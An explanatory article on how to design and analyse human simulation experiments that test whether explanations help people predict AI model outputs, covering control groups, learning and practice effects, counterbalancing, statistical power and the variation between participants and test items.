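# Statistical power, learning effects and participant choice in human simulation experiments

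## What does a human simulation experiment measure?

In a human simulation experiment, people try to predict what an AI model will output. The model might sort film reviews into positive and negative ones, or answer yes/no questions. Researchers count how often each participant's predictions match the model's outputs, usually to find out whether an explanation of the model makes people better at predicting it. The experiment measures what researchers call simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs.

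An explanation, in this field, is any material meant to show why a model produced a particular output. Highlighting is the simplest kind. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that labels a film review negative, where a highlighting method might mark the phrases "poorly acted" and "slow-moving". LIME, a widely used method, also scores each word. It fits a weighted sum to the model's behaviour on variations of one input, then lists the words with the largest weights. Other explanations take the form of if-then rules, heatmaps over a chart, or a paragraph of reasons that a language model writes for its own answer.

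None of these explanations is guaranteed to be correct. When Pruthi and colleagues ran seven highlighting methods on a sentiment task, all but one pair of methods shared 30% or less of their top-ranked words, so they cannot all have marked the words that mattered to the model. Asking people which explanations they like does not solve the problem either. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) found no evidence that participants' ratings of an explanation were related to correct predictions. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that ratings tracked prediction accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, so ratings are not a reliable guide when an explanation may be wrong. These problems make a test that people can pass or fail appealing.

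Participants can pass a simulation test without understanding the model. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, only 14 of the 51 people who saw fully correct explanations could name the pattern that separated the two classes, and some participants who predicted well described the wrong pattern.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

The two standard tasks come from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. They wanted something between an expensive trial with professionals doing their real job and a computed score that involves no people. With simplified tasks, researchers can recruit lay participants, who are cheaper and easier to find.

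In forward simulation, the participant predicts the model's output on a new input, "regardless of the true output", as Doshi-Velez and Kim put it. If the model classifies a glowing review as negative, "negative" is the right prediction.

In counterfactual simulation, the participant sees the model's output on one input and then predicts its output on an altered version. In one item from Hase and Bansal, the model had labelled the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The altered version read "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". LIME had given positive weight to "funny" and "moment" and a smaller negative weight to "sucks". The edit keeps both positive words and replaces "sucks" with the similar "bothers", so a participant who follows the explanation should predict a positive label, which is what the model gave.

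Doshi-Velez and Kim described a different counterfactual task, in which participants say what must change in the input to produce a different output. Hase and Bansal switched to predictions on ready-made edits because these are easier to collect in quantity than creative answers, and recent papers such as *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) follow Hase and Bansal's definition. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) still used the older version in *Rules or Weights?*, where participants moved a slider to change one attribute of a wine or a mushroom until they thought the model's classification would flip. Accuracies from the two versions are not directly comparable, because finding an edit takes a different skill from judging one.

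### One session from start to finish

In Hase and Bansal's forward test, for example, the participants were undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, and the model classified either film reviews or census records (by whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year).

1. In the learning phase, participants read 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's output. There were no explanations yet.
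2. In the first test, they predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs, without looking back at the examples.
3. They then returned to the same 16 examples, this time with an explanation attached to each.
4. In the second test, they predicted the model's output on the same test inputs again.

The first test serves as the no-explanation control, in which participants see the same examples and model outputs but no explanations. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier forward test had included one. Their counterfactual test was simpler, with no separate learning phase. Participants saw an input, its true label, the model's output and an altered version of the input, then predicted the model's output on the altered version. Later they repeated the same items with an explanation of the original output.

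In the forward test, participants never saw explanations for the test inputs, because an explanation can directly reveal the model's output. This problem is called label leakage. For example, LIME's display includes a predicted probability, which reveals the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that human-written explanations in two datasets gave the answer away about 85% and 97% of the time.

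### The explanation effect

Simulation accuracy is the share of a participant's predictions that match the model's output, whether or not that output is true. The explanation effect is a difference between two such accuracies, measured under the same conditions:

explanation effect = simulation accuracy with explanations − simulation accuracy without them

Pruthi and colleagues compare this to university admissions. A student who wants to predict an admissions committee's decisions can study past applications and their outcomes. If the committee also publishes its reasons, their value is how much they improve the student's accuracy on future applications. A form letter about the large number of applicants has no value by this measure because it doesn't help the student predict decisions.

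Participants' accuracy with explanations therefore can't be interpreted without a comparison to accuracy without them. Suppose participants who read explanations predict 70% of outputs correctly. If comparable participants without explanations predict 55% correctly, the effect is 15 percentage points. If they also reach 70%, the effect is zero, and if they reach 76%, the explanations lowered accuracy by 6 points.

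Researchers also need a control, because participants can beat chance without explanations. In Hase and Bansal's study, participants averaged 62.7% on film reviews and 70.7% on census records before they saw any explanations, where chance was 50%. An accuracy of 70% with explanations would therefore mean a gain of about seven points on the reviews and no gain on the census records.

Some experiments have no control group without explanations. Baer and colleagues showed 200 people artificial curves and asked which of two classes a simulated AI would assign to each. A heatmap marked the supposedly decisive stretch of the curve. In one group it covered the right stretch completely, and in the other three the overlap was 85%, 70% or 55%. Accuracy was 69.0% with complete overlap and 52.5% with 55% overlap. The 16.5-point gap is good evidence that accurate explanations beat inaccurate ones on this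 task, but it is not an explanation effect in the sense above, because no group saw the curves without a heatmap. The researchers designed the curves so that the decisive stretch would be hard to spot unaided. A baseline near 50% is therefore plausible, but they did not measure one.

Experiments without human participants use the same subtraction. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that controlled studies with people are hard to scale, and some researchers have a second AI model make the predictions instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for example, trains one such model with explanations and another without, and takes the difference in their accuracy.

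### Balancing by correctness

A participant can score well while knowing nothing about the model. Suppose the model answers 85 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. A participant who knows the true answers and predicts them every time will match the model on those 85 questions and miss on the other 15, for a simulation accuracy of 85%.

Balancing by correctness removes this shortcut. The researchers choose test items so that the model is right on half and wrong on half, and a participant who only gives true answers drops to 50%, which is chance. The figure of 85% is realistic. The wine model of Bin Rawshan and colleagues was 85.0% accurate, and the models of Hase and Bansal were between 81% and 83%. Hase and Bansal also balanced the labels, so that answering "positive" every time scored 50% as well. In their counterfactual test, the model's output stayed the same for half of the altered inputs,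 so always guessing "no change" gave no advantage.

Without balancing, the shortcut also makes real gains harder to detect, because a participant who already scores 85% by giving true answers can improve by at most 15 points, however good the explanation is.

However, a balanced test over-represents the model's mistakes, so its scores do not carry over to ordinary use. For example, two hypothetical participants could both score 60% on a balanced test, even though the first predicts the model correctly on 90% of the items the model gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong, while the second does so on 60% of each. On an ordinary mix of items, with the model right 85% of the time, the first would score 81% and the second would still score 60%.

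Some researchers instead keep participants from knowing the true answer. Bin Rawshan and colleagues relabelled "edible" and "poisonous" as "Type 1" and "Type 2". Lage, Chen and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, invented a system that recommends meals to an alien, whose tastes nobody has prior opinions about. Telling participants not to give their own answers is weaker protection. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave this instruction when they asked participants to predict a "robot's" answers to everyday factual questions, but a person with no idea what the robot will answer has little to go on except what seems true.

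### Same people or different people

The two accuracies in the subtraction can come from different people or the same people. In a between-participant design, each person sees only one condition, and the researchers assign people to conditions at random so that the groups are alike on average. Baer and colleagues used this design. In a within-participant design, each person is tested in more than one condition, as in Hase and Bansal's before-and-after sessions.

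Testing the same people twice, once in each condition, keeps differences in their ability out of the comparison. KPU's *Experimental Design*, a textbook chapter, notes that such designs need fewer participants to detect an effect of the same size. However, the first condition can affect results in the second, because people may improve with practice, get tired, or guess what the researchers hope to find. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) sets out the assumptions these designs rely on, including that results would not have drifted over time anyway and that the effect of one condition does not persist into the next.

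The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the participants take the conditions in the opposite order. It works badly here because participants can't unlearn what they learned from the explanations before a round without them, so the round without explanations normally comes first. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement in their second round to the explanations alone, but by then participants in the forward test have also read the 16 examples twice and already seen every test item once.

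### Confidence intervals and p-values

Accuracy measured on a limited number of people and items would differ somewhat if the researchers repeated the experiment. Confidence intervals and p-values describe this uncertainty. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, for example, accuracy was 6.6 points lower in the 85%-overlap group than in the group with fully correct explanations. The 95% confidence interval ran from 14.8 points lower to 1.7 points higher, and the p-value was 0.059.

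A confidence interval is a range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well, if the assumptions behind the calculation hold. "95%" means that over many valid studies, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. Here the interval includes both zero and a loss of almost 15 points, so the researchers were right to call the comparison inconclusive.

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no true effect and every other assumption also held. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is 0.05 or lower. The p-value is not the probability that the explanations are useless, and a p-value above 0.05 does not show that they are. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists both errors among 25 common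 misreadings. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 students, researchers and other professionals, and found such errors in every group.

### Other causes of an apparent gain

A small p-value also doesn't show what caused a result. Greenland and colleagues stress that it may be small because some assumption other than "no effect" was wrong. So when accuracy rises after people see explanations, several things other than the explanations may have caused the rise.

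A measured difference may be due to chance, particularly in a small study with low statistical power (the probability of getting a significant result when an effect of a given size exists). In before-and-after designs, chance can look like improvement, because a group that does unusually badly in the first round tends to do better in the second even without help. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that the largest gains in their study mostly came from groups that had started above average.

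Practice could also explain an improvement, since people may get better just by repeating the task or seeing more examples. Explanations also increase attention, because participants have more to read and spend longer thinking about each example. Hase and Bansal let people read the explained examples at their own pace, and acknowledge that they could have held the time constant instead. A placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no information about the model, is one way to separate the effect of the content from the effect of the extra attention.

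Scores also depend on participants' effort, which varies with who takes part and how the researchers pay them. Lage and colleagues recruited 450 crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online, and kept 191 after excluding those who failed too many practice questions, partly to remove people who were rushing for the money. If such screening removes more careless people from the explanation group than from the control group, or if only the explanation group can earn a bonus for accuracy, that group may score higher even when the explanations are useless.

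## How much do people learn about a model from examples alone?

People learn about a model just by seeing its outputs, so they may improve during a simulation experiment even if the explanations are useless. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) measured this learning separately from the effect of explanations. Feedback on 50 examples more than doubled people's accuracy at predicting a model's exact answers, while three kinds of explanation made no significant difference.

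### Predicting a model that answers questions about images

The model in this experiment took an image and a question about it, then chose one of 1,000 possible answers, a task called visual question answering (VQA). Chandrasekaran and colleagues picked seven common questions, including "Is it raining?", "What time is it?" and "What color is the umbrella?". Each of 280 crowdworkers saw one of these questions with 100 different images, 50 for training and 50 for testing.

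Each participant did one of two tasks. In failure prediction, they said whether the model would answer correctly. In exact-answer prediction, a form of forward simulation, they picked the answer they expected the model to give from the full list of 1,000. For the exact-answer task, the researchers paired the questions with random images, so most questions did not fit their image. A participant might have to predict the model's answer about the colour of an umbrella in a photo with no umbrella. Such a question has no true answer, so participants could not use one to predict the model's answer.

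During training, some participants saw the model's actual answer (or, in failure prediction, whether the model had been right) and a running score after every prediction. Others made the same 100 predictions without this feedback. Nobody got feedback in the test. Both groups therefore had equal practice with the interface and differed mainly in whether they had seen how the model behaved.

| Test accuracy | Failure prediction | Exact-answer prediction |
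|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 58.29% (always guess "correct") | 31.43% (always name the model's commonest answer to that question) |
| Participants without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| Participants with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Feedback added 13.09 points in failure prediction and 29.84 points in exact-answer prediction. Participants had more to learn in the exact-answer task. Without feedback, they did worse than the simple rule, because they couldn't know which of the 1,000 answers the model gave most often.

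Other participants also saw one of three explanations. The first was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves. The second was a pair of attention maps, which marked the image regions and question words that the model weighted most. The third was Grad-CAM, a heatmap of the image regions that contributed most to the model's top answer.

The researchers tried three arrangements: explanations throughout, with feedback in training; explanations and feedback in training only; and explanations in the test only, with no feedback. Accuracy never differed significantly from that of the matching group without explanations.

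This null result is less precise than the total of 280 people suggests. *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, assigned two people to each question for each type of explanation, or 14 people per group on each task. A 30-point gain shows up clearly in groups of that size, but a gain of a few points could easily go unnoticed.

Some of the explanations also contained little useful information. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the model's failures from its top five confidence values, and the network was right 61.43% of the time, barely better than always guessing "correct". Participants could hardly have learned much from a bar chart of the same values. A network trained on Grad-CAM heatmaps and the question was right 73.14% of the time, so the heatmaps may have been more informative, but participants given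 only feedback reached 75.75%.

### What the participants learned

Participants could most easily learn the model's most common answer to each question. According to the 2017 version, these answers were "no" for whether it was raining, "kitchen" for the room, "dog" for the animal and "black" for the umbrella. Participants also learned which answers the model might realistically give. When asked for the time, it gave periods such as "daytime" instead of clock times, which ruled out most answers a person might otherwise guess.

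Participants also noticed the model's visual shortcuts. When a question asked for the colour of something small or missing, the model often named the scene's main colour. It counted people badly, and its answers depended on the general look of the image. In comments after the task, participants mentioned the brightest colour, the most prominent object and the poor counting.

The baselines show roughly how much each kind of learning contributed. A person who learned only the most common answer would have gone from 21.27% to 31.43%, or up about 10 points. Participants with feedback scored almost 20 points above 31.43%, so about two-thirds of their gain seems to have come from linking particular images to particular answers. The split is approximate because the researchers took the most common answers from the dataset's training images, and the most common answers on the test images may have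 been different.

People can do better in training and still do worse in the test. In one variation, Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained people on groups of 4 to 16 images for which the model had given the same answer. These participants guessed the shared answer 68.7% of the time in training, compared with 49.3% for people who trained on single images. On single images in the test, those who had trained on groups scored 41.6%, and those who had trained on single images scored 51.1%. The groups made the common pattern obvious, but participants got less practice at judging one image at a time. An explanation that makes training examples easier could have the same drawback, so researchers need to test people on new inputs.

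### Why the control group needs examples too

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that feedback alone raised exact-answer accuracy by roughly 30 points. If they had compared only people who received both feedback and heatmaps with people who received neither, they would have found a difference of about that size and might have credited it to the heatmaps.

Any study that compares explained examples with no examples has this problem. An explained example contains an input, the model's output and an explanation, and the first two are informative without the third. The difference between the groups is therefore the sum of two effects:

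measured difference = learning from examples + explanation effect

A no-explanation control removes the effect of learning from examples only if both groups go through the examples the same number of times. Otherwise, part of that learning is counted in the measured effect of the explanations.

### Learning curves

The size of the error depends on how quickly people learn and when the researchers test them. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) followed 200 people over 50 rounds with feedback. In each round, participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, saw an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence, and then predicted whether the AI was right. Each colour actually had the same number of dots and the AI was right half the time, so participants could beat chance only by learning how its confidence related to its correctness.

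When high confidence meant that the AI was probably right, participants' accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten rounds to 86% in the last ten. Participants learned about as well when the AI was consistently overconfident (55% to 87%) or underconfident (62% to 88%). They had more trouble when the researchers reversed the signal, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. In that condition, average accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, but 44% of participants failed to get above 60% over the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

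Li and Steyvers described this learning with a standard rule from psychology, in which people correct their beliefs in proportion to how wrong they were:

new trust = old trust + learning rate × (outcome − expected probability)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. For example, someone who gave the AI a 65% chance of being right and then saw it fail has an error of −0.65, so their trust falls by 0.65 times their learning rate. A similar rule adjusts how much weight they give to the AI's stated confidence. Errors tend to be large at first and smaller later, so people usually improve quickly and then level off.

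In a before-and-after comparison, researchers can mistake this kind of learning curve for an effect of the explanation. In the standard condition, accuracy rose by 24 points between the first ten rounds and the last ten, which were about 40 rounds apart, so the gain was about 0.6 points per round. Suppose researchers had used the first 25 rounds as the control and added a useless explanation for the next 25. If accuracy rose in a straight line, they would have measured a gain of about 15 points.

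Explanations might also change how fast people learn without much effect on how much they eventually learn. In *The Impact of Explanations on AI Competency Prediction in VQA*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020) asked people to rank four types of question by how well a VQA model handled them. Each participant saw 100 examples in 25 blocks. The researchers scored each ranking by its correlation with the model's real strengths, where 1 is a perfect match. For one model, the fitted learning curve rose at most 0.011 per block without attention maps and 0.077 with them, but the final correlations were similar, at 0.76 and 0.81. Explanations would probably have seemed more helpful in an early test than in a late one. For a second model, the final correlations differed much more, at 0.61 without the maps and 0.92 with them. Each group had only ten people, so a few unusual participants could have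 strongly influenced either comparison.

People also differ in how much they learn from the same examples. In *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (Han, Balepur and colleagues, 2026), 45 crowdworkers decided which sentences of a machine translation from French a professional should redo. Over 16 tasks, people with intermediate or fluent French became better at choosing the sentences that mattered, while those with basic French did not. Two-thirds of the participants also saw transcripts or highlighted errors, so the overall improvement does not come from examples alone.

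### Memory limits

Participants can use only the examples they remember. Chandrasekaran and colleagues made remembering easier by giving each person a single question and letting them scroll back through earlier feedback during training. Hase and Bansal did not let people look back at the 16 learning examples during their forward test, so participants could have understood an example but forgotten it before they needed it.

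An explanation may help because it is easy to remember. "It names the main colour of the scene" is one short sentence, whereas the examples that support it could fill several screens. This would be a real benefit, but people might gain just as much from keeping the examples in view. Researchers could check by letting participants with and without explanations look back at the examples during the test. If the gap between the two groups closes, the explanations were mainly a memory aid.

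Participants also have to remember more when the model's behaviour is more complicated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a game in which players decide whether objects are defective with advice from an AI, and use feedback to learn when the AI makes mistakes. Researchers can set how many features the objects have, how many conditions define the AI's errors and how random those errors are. If the AI fails on every red object, players can learn this from a few examples. If it fails only on objects that are both red and square, they have to track combinations of features over many more rounds.

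### Learning to predict language models

The VQA participants had an easy learning problem in one respect, because they saw the same question 100 times. A language model can answer questions on almost any subject, and people may learn little from an example on one subject about how the model answers questions on another.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. Participants may therefore learn much less from 16 unrelated examples than from 16 similar ones, and a control group shown unrelated examples may barely improve.

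People who see no examples of a model's choices often use their own choices as a guide. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, paid 300 people for accurate predictions of choices that GPT-4o made on behalf of a user. In one problem, the model could give any part of 100 tokens to a stranger. GPT-4o gave 49 on average. Participants predicted 32, close to the 27 that they themselves had given, and those who gave more also predicted that the model would give more. Participants with more experience of generative AI were no more accurate, so everyday use does not seem to teach people what they would learn from feedback on the task.

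In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) also found that feedback affected how often people followed a model. Participants discussed reasoning questions with a language model that always argued for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the accurate assistant 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%.

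Jones and colleagues measured whether people followed advice, not whether they could predict a model's output. Their result applies most directly to failure prediction, where people need to know the true answer to tell whether the model was right. In forward simulation, people who see the model's output can check their predictions against it, even if they don't know whether the model was correct.

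Even with feedback, people may learn how capable a model is overall but miss its particular weaknesses. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI that was good at one thing to be good at others, and kept expecting this after seeing evidence against it. Teaching the weaknesses directly has had mixed results. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), lessons on a language model's failure patterns made people better at anticipating its failures in 10 academic subjects and worse in 4.

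### Practice effects and how to remove them

Some of the improvement from practice (the practice effect) is unrelated to the model. For example, participants get used to the interface or work out what the instructions mean. The rest comes from learning about the model. Fatigue and boredom lower accuracy, so participants may have learned something even if their scores stay flat.

People may learn little from repeated examples without feedback. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reported that when people got feedback on whether they had recognised AI-written text, their odds of being right rose by about 5% with each trial. A group without feedback did not improve significantly.

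In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) measured how people's accuracy changed after practice, with and without explanations. Their 189 participants tried to choose the ages at which an online calculator recommended that hypothetical people claim US Social Security payments. Everyone did ten practice scenarios, seeing the calculator's answer after each, and then ten test scenarios. One group of 63 saw only the answers, while another 63 also read useful explanations. Between practice and test, the average error fell from 3.23 to 2.87 years without explanations and from 2.95 to 2.52 years with them.

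The group without explanations improved by 0.36 years, and the second group, which saw explanations, improved by 0.43 years. If the researchers had studied only the second group, they might have credited the explanations with its whole improvement. Part of the improvement without explanations may also reflect effort, since participants earned accuracy bonuses only in the test.

Subtracting one improvement from the other leaves 0.07 years, which probably understates the effect of the explanations. They began after the first practice scenario, so they may already have been helping during practice. In the test, the explanation group's error was 0.35 years smaller. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), although the group earned significantly higher bonuses. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by measuring everyone's accuracy before showing any explanations.

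The most direct way to control for learning from examples is a between-participant design in which both groups see the same examples and only one sees explanations. Both groups get the same practice, so its effect cancels out in the comparison. Chandrasekaran and colleagues allowed each worker to do only one task, because anyone who came back would already know the model. They therefore needed a new person for every session, which slowed data collection. Sessions averaged 10 minutes for failure prediction and 24 minutes for exact answers, so only workers willing to do long tasks took part.

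Differences between people also affect comparisons between separate groups. In an informal trial of failure prediction without feedback, a VQA researcher scored 80% and another computer vision researcher scored 60%. If a small group happens to include a few people like the VQA researcher, its average can rise by more than the typical effect of explanations.

Counterbalancing the order, so that half the participants start with explanations and half start without them, cancels out the effect of practice. But the experiment will underestimate the effect of explanations if participants who see them first still remember what they learned during the part without explanations.

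For example, suppose that accuracy starts at 60%, practice adds 6 points in the second round, and explanations add 10 points that people fully retain. Participants who start without explanations score 60% and then 76%, so they do 16 points better with explanations. Those who start with explanations score 70% and then also 76%, because they keep the 10 points and gain 6 from practice. They appear to do 6 points worse with explanations. The average of +16 and −6 is 5 points, half the true effect. In general:

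counterbalanced estimate = explanation effect − ½ × carry-over

Carry-over here means the part of the gain that persists into a later round without explanations. If none of the gain persisted, the same calculation would give the correct 10 points.

A break between rounds helps only with effects that wear off. *TRAVERSE* (2024), a comparison of two driving simulators, used a random order and a gap of at least an hour to keep any ill effects of the first session from influencing the second. An hour may be enough for motion sickness to pass, but people can remember for much longer that a model always answers "kitchen". Researchers could use a different model in each round, but then they would have to make sure the models are equally hard to predict.

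Hase and Bansal's before-and-after design lacks a group that goes through both rounds with the same examples but no explanations. In the example above, such a group would improve by the 6 points that come from practice, while the explanation group would improve by 16, so subtracting one gain from the other gives the correct effect of 10 points. Differences in starting ability also matter less than in a simple comparison of two groups, because each person's first score serves as their own baseline.

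This remedy roughly doubles the number of participants, and everyone must complete both rounds. The subtraction also combines the random error of two measured gains. People who reread identical examples with nothing new added may start to skim and so learn less from the second reading than the explanation group does. The explanation group's extra attention would then count as part of the explanation effect. A fixed reading time makes skimming less tempting but doesn't ensure that people concentrate.

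## How many participants and test items does it take to detect a real gain?

A comparison group that studies the same examples removes the effect of practice, but a small study can still miss a real gain. If participants start at 60% accuracy and each predicts 30 outputs, it takes about 29 people per group to detect a gain of 10 percentage points and about 120 per group to detect a gain of 5. These figures depend on how much people are assumed to differ in ability, and they are too low if the study has too few test items.

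### Power and the minimum detectable effect

Statistical power, the chance of a significant result when an effect of a given size exists, rises with the number of participants. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which 65% of all people prefer the second of two chatbots. More than 80% of random samples of 100 people would show a significant preference for it, but only about 30% of samples of 25 people would.

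Power depends on the size of the true effect, which nobody knows in advance. Researchers can instead work out the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. For 80% power, the true effect has to be 2.8 standard errors from zero, as Gelman and Carlin (2014) note in *Beyond Power Calculations*. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value because of chance. So:

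minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × standard error

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of estimates to be significant.

Readers can apply this rule to published results by dividing the width of a 95% confidence interval by 3.92 to get the standard error. In the heatmap experiment by Baer and colleagues, the interval for 85% overlap was 16.5 points wide, so the standard error was about 4.2 points and the minimum detectable effect was about 12 points. If the less accurate heatmaps had lowered people's performance by 5 points, an experiment of this size would have detected the loss only about 22% of the time. The same conversion works for the intervals in Hase and Bansal's study.

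### From a target gain to a sample size

To plan a study, researchers start from the gain they want to detect. For a comparison of two accuracies at 80% power, the standard formula is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of independent answers needed in each group, p₁ is the accuracy without explanations and p₂ is the accuracy with them. The 7.85 is 2.8 squared, and p(1 − p) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer.

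For a gain from 60% to 65%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025, or about 1,470 answers per group. For a gain from 60% to 70%, it gives 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 350 per group. Because the formula squares the gain, detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many answers.

These numbers assume that every answer comes from a different person. In practice, each participant predicts many outputs, and someone who gets one right is more likely than average to get the next one right too. A second answer from the same person therefore adds less information than an answer from someone new. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the required number of answers by the design effect:

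design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of answers per person, and ρ (the intraclass correlation) is the share of the variance in answers that comes from lasting differences between people. If ρ is 0, a person's answers are no more alike than answers from different people. If ρ is 1, each person is always right or always wrong, so one answer is enough to tell which.

Suppose ρ is 0.05 and average accuracy is 60%. About two-thirds of people then have a true accuracy between 49% and 71%. With 30 answers each, the design effect is 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45. Detecting the 5-point gain takes 1,470 × 2.45 ≈ 3,600 answers per group, or 120 people. Detecting the 10-point gain takes about 29 people per group.

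| True gain from 60% | Independent answers per group | People per group, ρ = 0.02 | People per group, ρ = 0.05 | People per group, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 4,130 | 218 | 337 | 537 |
| 5 points | 1,470 | 78 | 120 | 191 |
| 10 points | 350 | 19 | 29 | 46 |

Adding items to a test soon helps very little. At ρ = 0.05, 10 answers from one person are worth about 7 independent answers, 30 are worth about 12, and 100 are worth about 17. One person's answers can never be worth more than 20 independent ones, so detecting a 5-point gain takes at least 74 people per group, however long the test is.

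The visual question answering experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues had only 14 people per group, though each person made 50 test predictions. The minimum detectable effect on the exact-answer task was about 14 points at ρ = 0.05, so the experiment could have missed even a 10-point gain.

### Published estimates of ρ

The value of 0.05 is an assumption, but researchers can check it against studies that report how much participants differed. In *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020), 99 crowdworkers judged whether a robot had chosen the best route for a given set of priorities, with or without an explanation. Each person judged three routes. In a statistical model of their answers, the variance was 0.25 between participants and 0.29 between questions. This kind of model fixes the remaining variance at 3.29, so ρ was 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.29 + 3.29), or about 0.065.

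In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues asked 85 doctors and medical students whether they agreed with an AI's findings on chest X-rays. Each person saw 80 images. The variance between participants was only 0.056, which makes ρ about 0.015. They may have differed so little because they all had some training in reading X-rays and had passed a short quiz.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) provides a third figure in its plan to test whether AI-written research guidelines help people answer multiple-choice questions. Its simulations suggested that 106 participants, answering 48 questions each, would give a 90% chance of detecting a gain of about 8 points. If the two groups were equal in size and people got 40% to 60% of the questions right, these numbers imply a ρ of about 0.05.

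None of these participants had to predict a model's output, so the figures are only a guide for simulation experiments. Based on them, 0.05 seems a reasonable value for ρ. Detecting a 5-point gain would take about 70 people per group if ρ were 0.015, and about 140 if it were 0.065.

Ratings can depend far more on the individual than accuracy does. In the robot study, lasting differences between people accounted for about 56% of the unexplained variance in their reported confidence. With ρ at 0.56, 30 ratings from one person provide less information than two independent ratings. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations* (2026), consistent differences in how highly participants scored explanations made up 55% of the unexplained variance on one dataset and 80% on another. But the figure was only about 8% in *Generating Clinical Vignettes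 that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), where 100 people rated the quality of short patient descriptions.

### Why more people cannot make up for too few test items

Test items vary too. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) give the example of a psychologist who shows people photographs of faces from two ethnic groups and wants conclusions that hold for other participants and other faces. Similarly, researchers who test explanations on 30 film reviews usually want to know whether the explanations would help with other reviews.

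An explanation can help on one item and mislead on another. Kayser and colleagues found that explanations with many errors made clinicians less accurate when the AI was right, but a poor explanation could help them notice when the AI was wrong.

Suppose that explanations raise accuracy by 20 points on half of all possible items and lower it by 10 points on the other half. The average gain is 5 points, and the gain on a typical item is 15 points above or below that average. If the researchers pick 30 items at random, they may happen to pick more of one kind than the other. The standard error from this source alone is 15 / √30, or 2.7 points, and recruiting more participants does nothing to reduce it. The two sources of error combine as follows:

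(standard error)² = (error from participants)² + (spread of the gain across items)² / number of items

With 120 people per group, the error from participants is about 1.8 points, so the total error is about 3.3 points. The study has 80% power to detect a gain on those particular 30 items, but only about 33% power to detect a gain on items in general. With an unlimited number of people, the second figure would rise only to about 45%. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* (Westfall, Kenny and Judd, 2014) showed that when everyone responds to the same items, adding participants raises power only towards a maximum that depends on the items and can be low. In the example, reaching 80% power for items in general would take at least 71 items, however many people took part.

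A study can use more items without making sessions longer. If the same 240 people each answered 30 questions drawn from a pool of 120, power would rise from about 33% to about 60%, with the same total number of answers. Researchers can run a model on as many inputs as they like, so enlarging the pool is often easy, but it takes more work when someone has to write or check each item by hand.

Ignoring the variation between items also produces false positives. Suppose the average gain across all items is zero, but the gain varies by 15 points from item to item. If researchers use 30 items and 120 people per group, and their test accounts only for differences between people, they will get a significant result about 28% of the time instead of 5%.

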